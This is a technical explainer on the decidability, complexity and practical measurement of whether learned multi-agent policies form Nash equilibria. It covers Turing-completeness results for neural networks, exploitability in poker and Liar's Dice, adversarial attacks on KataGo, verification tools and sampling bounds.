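A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens in its context window. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model with a maximum input length is equivalent to a finite automaton. A window of 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can have 100,000^200,000 = 10^1,000,000 different contents.

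A language-model agent may also write to files or a database. If this external storage can grow without limit, so can the number of modes, but a single one-terabyte disk keeps the number finite, at about 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

All these counts are upper limits on the number of states a policy needs. A recurrent network that has learned tit-for-tat may have 10^2466 possible hidden states, but tit-for-tat can be carried out with only two.

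### What the Turing-completeness theorems assume

Researchers have proved that several kinds of neural network are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. These results are consistent with the finite counts above because each proof allows some part of the system to grow.

For recurrent networks, Siegelmann and Sontag's proofs from the 1990s use numbers with unlimited digits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use the same device, which stores a whole tape of zeros and ones in one number. Each 0 becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The tape 0110 is therefore

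1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256 = 125/256 ≈ 0.488.

The number is at most 1/2 if the first symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 if the first symbol is 1. This gap lets a network identify the first symbol with a continuous function, the only kind these networks can compute. To add a symbol to the front, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. It reverses these steps to remove the symbol.

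Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit fixed-point number can hold 16 symbols, and 256 such numbers can hold 4,096. A program that needs a longer tape needs more precision. With fixed precision, the theorem no longer applies and the network is a finite automaton.

Fixed precision isn't enough to put transformers that write intermediate tokens in the decidable case, because the text can serve as memory. Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window can grow. Their transformer uses the window as a queue. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one joins, so the contents of the Turing machine's tape circulate through the window. A transformer with a window of length s is as powerful as a Turing machine with s cells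 of memory, up to a constant factor. By contrast, Bergsträßer and colleagues study idealised transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens, which are equivalent to finite automata even if their input can have any length.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many of the published proofs don't describe a single transformer at all. They describe a family of transformers, with longer windows or higher precision for longer inputs. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so its power depends on the software that decides which tokens enter the window. Cui and colleagues compare several methods:

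- If the software replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, everything the system remembers has to fit in the window. The system therefore has finitely many modes.
- If the software keeps a longer string outside the window, the model can read from the front and add tokens to the back. When each step removes one token and adds one, the string stays as long as the original input, so the memory is proportional to the input's length.
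- If the model can read from and write to an unlimited memory, the system is Turing-complete.

An endless game complicates the method with the longer string because every round brings a new observation. If the software adds these observations without removing as many tokens, the string keeps growing and the number of modes has no limit.

Schuurmans demonstrates the method with unlimited memory on an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A simple program stores the model's outputs in a dictionary and uses them to build the next prompt. The model and the program together simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can run any program. The machine has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so checking the model's responses to a finite list of prompts is enough to verify the simulation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*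 (2024) removes the external memory but lets the model's chain of thought grow without limit. Cui and colleagues explain that this construction adds at most two tokens per step, so the string can become longer than the input.

| System | What has to grow | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | digits in each hidden value | finite automaton |
| Transformer that writes intermediate tokens | context window | finite automaton |
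| Language model with read-write memory | external store | finite automaton |
| Language model with a chain of thought outside its window | generated string | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input's length |

An agent whose memory store can grow can carry out the policy from the halting proof, so no algorithm can check all such agents, even against memoryless deviations. A tool can have the same effect. Cui and colleagues note that a system whose software can run arbitrary programs is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

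### How hard it is to check a network

Research on verifying networks often starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a network accepts any input. Checking equilibrium is at least as hard, as a small game shows. In each round, agent 1 either sends agent 2 a letter or stops. When agent 1 stops, agent 2's network accepts or rejects the letters it has received. Agent 1 earns 1 if the network accepts and 0 otherwise, and agent 2 always earns 0. If agent 1's policy is never to stop, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the network accepts no input.

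*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole input and give one answer. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies the same setting for state space models, a type of recurrent network whose hidden state follows a linear update rule. Satisfiability is undecidable for both types of model if precision is unlimited.

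The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For state space models, the proof uses a network that checks the run of a two-counter machine. A counter can't exceed n in n steps, so storing it takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million steps.

Satisfiability is decidable for both kinds of network in fixed precision. Alsmann and Lange prove that if a state space model accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits, so an algorithm can stop searching at that length. When the number of bits is constant, the problem is PSPACE-complete for the main class of state space models. The algorithm can guess the input letter by letter and store only the current hidden state and a step counter, instead of listing every hidden state. A hidden state of 256 values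 of 32 bits each takes up one kilobyte, although the search may take an astronomical number of steps.

Satisfiability can be harder to decide for transformers. Sälzer and colleagues show that in fixed precision it is NEXPTIME-hard for their encoders, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time with guessing. For the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, it is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

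The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of size polynomial in N that can count to 2^(2ᴺ), which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = 6. The shortest input that such a transformer accepts can also be doubly exponentially long, so agent 1 may have to send that many letters before it gains anything. With discounting, a gain that arrives so late is negligible, and a check with a tolerance can ignore it.

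### A finite and known game

A feedforward policy has one mode, but a game with continuous states can provide the memory that the policy lacks. Bournez and colleagues prove that a small network can simulate any Turing machine by repeatedly computing the next state from the current one, if the arithmetic is exact. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer has more than four neurons.

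We can turn this into a game in which agent 2's network chooses each new state. At the start, agent 1 either takes an exit worth 0 or picks a state from a given starting box. If it picks a state, it earns 1 if play ever enters a target box. Taking the exit is a best response exactly when no state in the starting box leads to the target. Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every such network, even though both policies are memoryless.

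A limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of that many marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary. Finite precision also makes the problem decidable. Four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible combinations of values, so the sequence of states must eventually repeat.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) finds the same division for systems of several neural agents with real-valued states. The agents' networks may be feedforward or recurrent, and the environment may make any choice that its rules allow. An algorithm can decide every LTL property over a fixed number of steps, but no algorithm can decide every LTL property over an infinite run.

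It may still be possible to prove a property of a particular network. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which a recurrent network receives two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 in each round and updates its hidden value z by the rule

z_new = max{0, max{0, x₂ − x₁} − max{0, x₁ + x₂} + z}.

Suppose z starts at 0 and we want to prove that it never exceeds 2. A fast method that tracks only the range of each term bounds z by 1 after one round, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it can't prove this. But x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, so z can never rise. It stays at 0, which proves the property for a run of any length.

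The algorithm also needs a description of the game as input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that checking behaviour over many steps requires a known transition function or a cautious approximation of it. Suppose an agent can exit for a reward of 0.5 or toss a coin for a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Exiting is optimal exactly when the probability of heads is at most 0.5. If we can learn that probability only by tossing the coin, no finite number of tosses can distinguish with certainty between 0.5 and a slightly higher value. For a policy trained in a simulator, the simulator's code can serve as the description of the game, but the answer then applies only to the simulator.

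### Hidden states and private notes

If agents see only signals about the state, the deviating agent faces a POMDP. In an endless game, the exact check is then decidable only against bounded deviations, even if every policy is a feedforward network. Poker also hides part of the state, but a hand ends after finitely many moves, so an algorithm can in principle examine every possible deviation.

Language-model agents can create their own hidden information. They usually choose tokens at random, with probabilities that the model calculates. If an agent writes private notes this way and keeps them in its context for later rounds, its memory changes at random and stays hidden from the other agents, like the memory of the policy that simulates a probabilistic automaton. No algorithm can therefore check all such agents against unlimited deviations, even though a fixed context gives each one finitely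 many modes.

There are several ways to avoid this problem:

- The agent can delete its notes after each round. The random choices then affect only its current action, which is harmless.
- It can make its notes public, so that the others know its mode.
- It can choose tokens deterministically, for example by always taking the most likely one. Cui and colleagues assume deterministic choices in their model, and they also allow random sampling with a fixed seed, which makes the sequence of choices repeatable.

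### What learning algorithms return

The output of a learning algorithm can need more memory than the policies it uses during training. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares algorithms for games with a fixed number of rounds and two agents whose interests are opposed. Some of these algorithms return a single Markov policy for each agent, which depends only on the current state and the round number. Such a policy is memoryless if the state includes the round number.

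Nash V-learning instead returns what Li and colleagues call a nested mixture of Markov policies. The agent draws from the policies used in training and has to remember each draw because it affects later ones. This requires storing information from the whole training run. Leaving out constant factors, Nash V-learning needs space S(A + B)T, where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions, and T is the number of training samples. Li and colleagues' algorithm, ME-Nash-QL, returns a single Markov policy for each agent and needs space SABH, where H is the number of rounds.

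For example, with 1,000 states, 10 actions per agent, 20 rounds and a billion samples, the formulas give 20 trillion for Nash V-learning and 2 million for ME-Nash-QL.

Li and colleagues also record whether an algorithm outputs a "Nash policy", by which they mean that the agents' policies are independent of each other. Several algorithms, including Nash V-learning, don't output one. If the output coordinates the agents' random choices, it isn't a profile of separate policies, so the Nash inequality doesn't directly apply to it.

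We can't replace a mixture of policies with its average. Suppose an opponent secretly chooses between "always heads" and "always tails" with equal probability, and another agent earns 1 per round for matching it. The agent earns 0.5 on average in the first round and 1 in every later round, because it has learned which policy the opponent chose. Against the average policy, which tosses a new coin each round, it would earn 0.5 per round on average. Zhu and Lin prove that the average policy and the mixture generally give different payoffs in games with several states.

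They also prove that finding a best response to a mixture is as hard as solving an MDP with a hidden context, a fact set by chance at the start that affects the rest of the game. They suggest, but don't prove, that this problem may be uncomputable in endless games. Li and colleagues study games with a last round, so in principle an algorithm can check even a nested mixture.

### Policies that are still learning

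If agents keep learning, their policies can change every round. We can freeze the networks and check the frozen profile, but the result may no longer hold after the next update.

Another option is to treat the whole learning algorithm as the policy, so that its memory includes the network's weights. A million 32-bit weights have 2^32,000,000 possible combinations of values, or about 10^9,600,000. Many theoretical learning rules also make smaller updates as the rounds go on. Following such a rule exactly requires a round counter and weights with no limit on their digits, so the number of modes is infinite.

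The record of a training run is not enough to determine whether an agent would have earned more with some fixed policy, as D'Andrea and Light (2026) explain in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A different policy would have led to different states and given the other agents different data to learn from, so the answer depends on how they would have changed their policies in response.

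D'Andrea and Light therefore define a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, which applies to the whole collection of policy profiles that the learners pass through. An agent knows the current state but not which profile from the collection is in use. It may replace its action in this round with a fixed action, after which everyone follows the profile in use. The collection is an equilibrium if no agent can gain on average from such a replacement in any state that occurs. They prove that two common types of learning algorithm approach such an equilibrium in finite discounted games under mild conditions, even if the policies never converge.

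A collection can pass this test even if every profile in it fails the Nash check. In one of D'Andrea and Light's games, two agents decide whether to invest. Each agent receives 1 per round in the good state and 0 in the poor state, and investing costs 0.5. The chance of moving from the poor state to the good state is 0 if neither agent invests, 1/3 if one does and 2/3 if both do. The good state continues with probability 3/4 whatever the agents do, so neither invests there. The discount factor is 0.8.

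Suppose that half of the time agent 1 invests with probability 2/3 in the poor state and agent 2 never does, and half of the time the roles are reversed. The table shows how much agent 1 gains by changing its action once in the poor state, as an unnormalised discounted sum:

| Profile in use | Gain from investing | Gain from not investing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 invests with probability 2/3 | 0.038 | −0.077 |
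| Agent 2 invests with probability 2/3 | −0.038 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.038 |

Neither agent gains on average from either change, so the collection is an equilibrium in D'Andrea and Light's sense. But neither profile is a Nash equilibrium. When agent 2 never invests, agent 1 can raise its total from 0.385 to 0.5 by always investing in the poor state. The average policies are not a Nash equilibrium either. Under them, each agent invests with probability 1/3 and would gain by always investing, which is the best response whenever the other agent invests with probability below 1/2.

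If the learners settle on a single profile that visits every state, D'Andrea and Light's definition reduces to that of a Markov perfect equilibrium, a memoryless profile that is a Nash equilibrium from every state. The ordinary check then applies.

### A verdict for each kind of policy

The following table covers the exact check in a finite, known game with no last round, where every agent sees the state and all actions. "In principle" means that an algorithm always finishes, however long it takes.

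| Learned policy | Memory modes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, current state only | 1 | decidable in principle |
| Feedforward network, four stacked observations with 1,000 possible values each | about 10⁹ | decidable in principle |
| Recurrent network, 256 values of 32 bits | up to 10^2466 | decidable in principle |
| Recurrent network with unlimited precision | no limit | outside the decidable case |
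| Transformer with a fixed context and no private random notes | up to 10^1,000,000 | decidable in principle |
| Transformer with a fixed context that keeps private random notes | up to 10^1,000,000 | decidable only against bounded deviations |
| Secret mixture of finite-memory policies | finite | decidable against bounded deviations; no general method known for all deviations |
| Language-model agent with a store that can grow | no limit | outside the decidable case |
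| Learning algorithm whose updates keep shrinking | no limit | outside the decidable case, but each frozen profile can be checked like any other network |

If the state is hidden, policies marked "decidable in principle" in the table can be checked only against bounded deviations. If the game has a fixed last round, the check is decidable in principle for every policy in the table, as long as the policy always produces an action.

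### Finite but astronomically large

The undecidability theorems don't rule out checking a learned policy, such as a recurrent network with 8,192 bits of memory, because every computer has finite memory. If the deviating agent can follow the network's modes, the known algorithm works for machines of every finite size and is practical for small ones.

But the same argument applies to any program on a physical computer. A deterministic machine with 8,192 bits of memory and no further input either halts within 2^8192 steps or repeats an earlier memory state and runs forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such machines, but this doesn't help us find out whether a complicated program will stop. If we fix the size of the network and the game in advance, there are only finitely many cases, even with hidden states, so a table of all the right answers exists, but we may have no way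 to work out its entries.

A finite network can also behave like an unlimited one for a long time. If a network simulates a counter machine using 32-bit counters, it behaves exactly like the idealised network in the undecidability proof until a counter passes four billion and overflows. The finite limit guarantees that a search will end, but it doesn't provide a faster method than searching.

Whether the check is practical depends less on how many modes are possible than on how many the network needs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) calls the finite-state machines that finite-precision neural controllers represent "prohibitively large" and extracts smaller machines to verify instead. If two machines can use an unlimited grid as memory, testing alone is not enough to show that they agree. The paper proves that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such machines, a length such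 that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input.

One could extract a small machine from a learned policy and run the equilibrium check on that machine. The result applies to the original network only if the two behave alike after every history that a deviating agent could cause. Proving this can be very hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether two transformers of the kind they study accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete.

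## What can be established about a learned policy in practice?

In games with up to tens of millions of decision points, a computer can run the exact check on a neural policy by first turning the network into a table. In larger games, researchers usually train attackers instead. This can show that a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, but it can't prove that it is one. Both approaches measure how much an agent could gain by deviating.

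### Exploitability and NashConv

NashConv, a common measure in multi-agent learning, adds up what each agent could gain from a best response:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max_τ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ) − uᵢ(σ) ].

NashConv is zero exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of agents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the same definition for two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. In these games the agents' current payoffs cancel, so NashConv is the total that the two best responses earn.

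Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Agent 1 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while agent 2 plays each move a third of the time. Agent 1 can't gain by changing its policy, because every policy averages 0 against agent 2's. Agent 2 can gain 0.25 per game on average by always playing paper, which wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time.

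| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain | NashConv | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half rock | even | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| half rock | half rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| always rock | always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row the exploitability is 0.125, but one agent can gain twice that. With n agents, an exploitability of ε guarantees only that no agent gains more than nε. NashConv itself is a safe tolerance for an ε-Nash equilibrium.

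### What an attacker can prove

If an exact best response gains 0.01, no deviation gains more. If a trained attacker gains 0.3, the profile is not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.3. But the attacker is only one deviation, so if it gains nothing, a better attacker might still gain something.

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a secret 20-digit binary code and 0 otherwise, with no hints about the code. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million times. An attacker that learns from 10,000 random attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing a reward, so it will probably fail to learn the code, even though a deviation that always succeeds exists.

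Any numbers that meet the linear program's constraints prove a bound, so finding the best response isn't always necessary. Rudolph and colleagues use a simpler argument for Dark Hex, a board game in which the players can't see each other's moves. On a 3 × 3 board, they give a deterministic policy for the first player that wins with probability 1 against an opponent who moves at random. Random play has some chance of producing any possible sequence of replies, so no opponent can beat a policy that never loses to it.

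### Exact results, from poker to neural networks

In a card game, a deviating agent can't see its opponent's hand, so it must choose one action for each information set, which is a group of states that look the same to it. If the game always ends, an algorithm can still find a best response by working backwards. At each information set, the algorithm weights the possible states by how likely chance and the opponent are to produce them, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

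The best-known use of this check is in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College. Nobody could compute worst-case performance in the full game until Johanson and colleagues presented a faster method in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced a policy so close to equilibrium that they called the game "essentially weakly solved", a description they repeated in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). They computed the policy by dividing the game into 110,565 subgames shared among 199 workers. A second set of Swarthmore slides puts the policy's exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, whereas folding every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand.

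That policy was a very large table, not a neural network. To check a network in the same way, Fan and Farina run it on every information set and record its action probabilities in a table. The network's hidden states no longer matter, because the table shows how the network acts after everything an agent could have observed.

Rudolph and colleagues released software that does the rest of the calculation for five games. It represents the two policies as vectors x and y, so that agent 1's payoff is xᵀAy for a payoff matrix A. The product Ay contains everything about agent 2's policy that matters to agent 1, so the software can find agent 1's best response in a single pass through agent 1's information sets. The matrix is too big to store, so the software generates its entries as it needs them. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the computer.

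One of the five games is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The players take turns making ever higher bids about all four dice, until one of them challenges the last bid. There are 4 × 5 = 20 possible bids, so 2²⁰ different sets of bids may have occurred. A player's own dice can show 15 combinations, which gives 15 × 2²⁰, or about 15.7 million, information sets. (Fan and Farina count 52.4 million, partly because they distinguish between the two dice.)

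Fan and Farina trained transformer policies for three of these games. The table shows average exploitability for their method, VRPO, and for the best of four older methods under the same settings. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The last column shows what a conventional solver, which improves a table directly, achieved in Rudolph and colleagues' tests. "Abrupt" means that a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses their turn.

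| Game | VRPO | Best older neural method | Table-based solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.0010 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.0004 |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | – |

On average, these neural policies are some way from an exact equilibrium. Liar's Dice has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.092 means a perfect opponent would win about 54.6% of games if it played each role half the time. Such a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.184 but not for any ε below 0.092. The table-based solver comes much closer to equilibrium in the two board games, so the games themselves do not prevent a smaller gap.

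A convergence theorem for the training method does not remove the need to check the learned policy. The double oracle algorithm repeatedly computes best responses, and its exploitability provably falls to zero if those responses are exact. Rudolph and colleagues tested PSRO, a version that learns approximate best responses with neural networks. In Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of the PSRO settings they tried ended with an exploitability of about 1, the worst possible.

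The result of a check also depends on how the software turns the network's outputs into actions. Fan and Farina calculate exploitability at temperature 1, which means sampling actions with the probabilities the network gives. But their agents play no-limit poker at temperature 0.1, which strongly favours the likeliest actions, and the card game Dou Dizhu at temperature 0, which always picks the likeliest. These are different policies, and a network that plays rock-paper-scissors almost perfectly at temperature 1 would be maximally exploitable at temperature 0.

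Dou Dizhu has at least 10⁵³ information sets, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, so Fan and Farina play their agents against other programs. Such matches don't measure exploitability. For example, a policy that always plays rock wins every game against one that always plays scissors, but it loses every game to paper. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) extends exact measurement to longer two-player games whose exploitability is still quick to calculate.

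### Attacks on Go programs

Go is also far too large for an exact check. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo stays fixed while the attacker learns. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but can't see the network's weights.

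Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. This "cyclic" attack won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attackers lose to amateurs, so matches against ordinary strong opponents would not have revealed the problem.

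KataGo's developer added examples of the cyclic attack to its training. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without search, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports. But a further-trained version of the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: positions added to KataGo's training, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how attackers did against each defence after training specifically to beat it. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research.

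| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
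| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. After the nine rounds of training, the defended program won most of its games against nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against it.

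An attacker's win rate shows that a profile is not an equilibrium only if it is higher than the attacker would get by following the profile. If two copies of KataGo play each other and take each colour half the time, each wins half the games. An attacker that wins 78% against such a program raises its win probability by 0.28, so the profile is not an equilibrium. An attacker that wins 42% or 27% has found a real weakness, since it is otherwise a poor player. But it would do better by playing as KataGo does, so its result doesn't rule out an equilibrium.

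Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Even if that approach succeeded, it would not prove a bound on what the next attacker could gain.

### What verification tools handle

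PRISM-games is a program for analysing stochastic games whose states, actions and probabilities the user writes out in a modelling language. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes version 3.0. Earlier versions supported turn-based zero-sum games, and this one added simultaneous moves and Nash equilibria. It handles two agents, or two coalitions that each act as one agent. The paper's case studies include robot navigation, computer security and power control.

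The tool computes its own policies and does not check a profile the user supplies. It looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff or, if the agents minimise costs, the lowest total cost. For games with a fixed number of rounds, it finds an exact solution by working backwards and solving a one-round game in every state. For games without a fixed end, it approximates the solution by value iteration and requires conditions that ensure the game stops.

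One of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' examples shows why computing an equilibrium differs from checking one. A player and a two-member coalition choose how far to cooperate, and each cell gives the player's payoff followed by the coalition's:

| | Coalition: nobody cooperates | Coalition: one cooperates | Coalition: both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player refuses | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

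The tool selects full cooperation because it has the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, but if two learning systems had settled on it, the tool's output would not show whether their profile was stable.

One can still check a given profile by using PRISM, the single-agent model checker that PRISM-games extends, to solve the MDP that each agent faces. EVE, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues also mention, covers games without chance. It determines whether an LTL property holds in some or all equilibria, not whether a particular profile is an equilibrium.

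Neural perception adds a step to the analysis. In a neuro-symbolic game, a network might sort continuous sensor readings into a few categories, which ordinary program rules then use to choose the action. An exact analysis has to find the regions of sensor readings that the network puts in the same category. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for a closely related task, finding every input for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but covered only 90.5% of the unsafe region. The missing part matters for an equilibrium check because a deviating agent might steer the game into it. These methods only describe the network. Checking a profile or computing an equilibrium requires a separate calculation, which could use that description.

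Most tools in Marzari and colleagues' survey examine one decision at a time. They can prove, for example, that a robot never chooses "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly wrong. Only three of the methods in the survey's main comparison analyze several steps. The comparison covers robustness and safety, but not whether an agent could gain by deviating from its policy.

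Recurrent networks are harder to verify because of their hidden state. The usual approach copies the network once for each round, up to a fixed number of rounds, and treats the copies as one long feedforward network. Methods that instead bound the hidden state tend to include values that no real history could produce, so they may report a failure that can never happen. Marzari and colleagues know of no general way to recognise such cases.

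The survey defines the multi-agent verification problem only for teams with a shared goal. A team fails if any member can reach a hidden state in which it acts unsafely, so one can examine the members separately. Marzari and colleagues leave the verification of competing agents as an open problem. They also leave transformers open, because many verification methods rely on networks being piecewise linear, and the attention mechanism is not.

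### Extracting a smaller machine

One way to avoid checking a recurrent network's hidden state directly is to replace the network with a small finite-state machine and check the machine. Marzari and colleagues describe work that builds such a machine by dividing the hidden states into finitely many classes, each of which becomes a memory mode. Even recording only whether each of 256 hidden values is high or low gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, classes, so the method needs a network that uses only a few of them.

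The machine only needs to approximate the network. Suppose that after every possible history, the probabilities they give to any set of actions differ by at most δ. Then the chance that they first act differently in any given round is at most δ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing the network with the machine changes another agent's normalised discounted payoff by at most δ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.01. The agent's gain from deviating is the difference between two payoffs, so it changes by at most 0.02. If the check shows that the agent can gain at most 0.03 against the machine, it can gain at most 0.05 against the network.

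The bound δ must hold for every history, but comparing policies on recorded games checks only the histories that occurred in those games. For deterministic policies, δ is either zero or the maximum possible, since at each history the two policies either choose the same action or differ completely.

### What sampling can certify

If the game is available only as a simulator, we can estimate payoffs by playing it many times. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the runs are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the average of N runs is within t of the true payoff with probability at least 1 − η if

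N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2t²).

To test one deviation, we compare its payoff with the payoff from following the profile. About 22,000 runs of each are enough to estimate both payoffs to within 0.01, with 95% confidence overall. If the measured gain from deviating is above 0.02, we can conclude with the same confidence that the profile is not an equilibrium.

This requires choosing the deviation before the test runs begin. If 1,000 deviations each have a 50% chance of winning any game, the best record over 100 games will typically be about 66 wins. Anyone who picked that deviation and judged it by the same 100 games would see a gain that doesn't exist. Rudolph and colleagues avoid a similar bias when they compare training methods by choosing the best settings in one set of runs and measuring them in a fresh set.

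Sampling can also rule out every deviation on a finite list. Testing all 65,536 deterministic two-round policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the same precision takes about 74,000 runs per policy, because the number needed per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The total is still 4.8 billion runs, and the test doesn't show what a policy outside the list could gain.

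To cover all deviations, we need to estimate the game. Suppose we know the rewards, the deviating agent faces a finite MDP whose state it can see, and the simulator can start from any state we choose. We can then sample every action in every state, build an estimated MDP and solve it. If the average value of the next state, estimated from the samples, is within t of the true average for every state and action, the estimated best-response payoff is off by at most γt/(1 − γ).

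For an MDP with 60 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, this method needs about 412 million samples to find the best-response payoff to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That is about 3.4 million for each of the 120 combinations of state and action. A small measured gain would then be evidence that no deviation gains much, even one that nobody has tried.

The simulator must be able to start from any state. If it always starts from the beginning, ordinary runs may never visit the states that a deviation would exploit. If 10,000 runs of the given profile contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the profile fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs, but only while every agent follows it. A deviating agent can deliberately seek out states that would otherwise almost never occur.

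More runs also can't correct for differences between the simulator and the real system. The same formula shows how these differences add up. With γ = 0.9, if the simulator's average value for the next state is off by 0.01, the best-response payoff can be off by 0.09.
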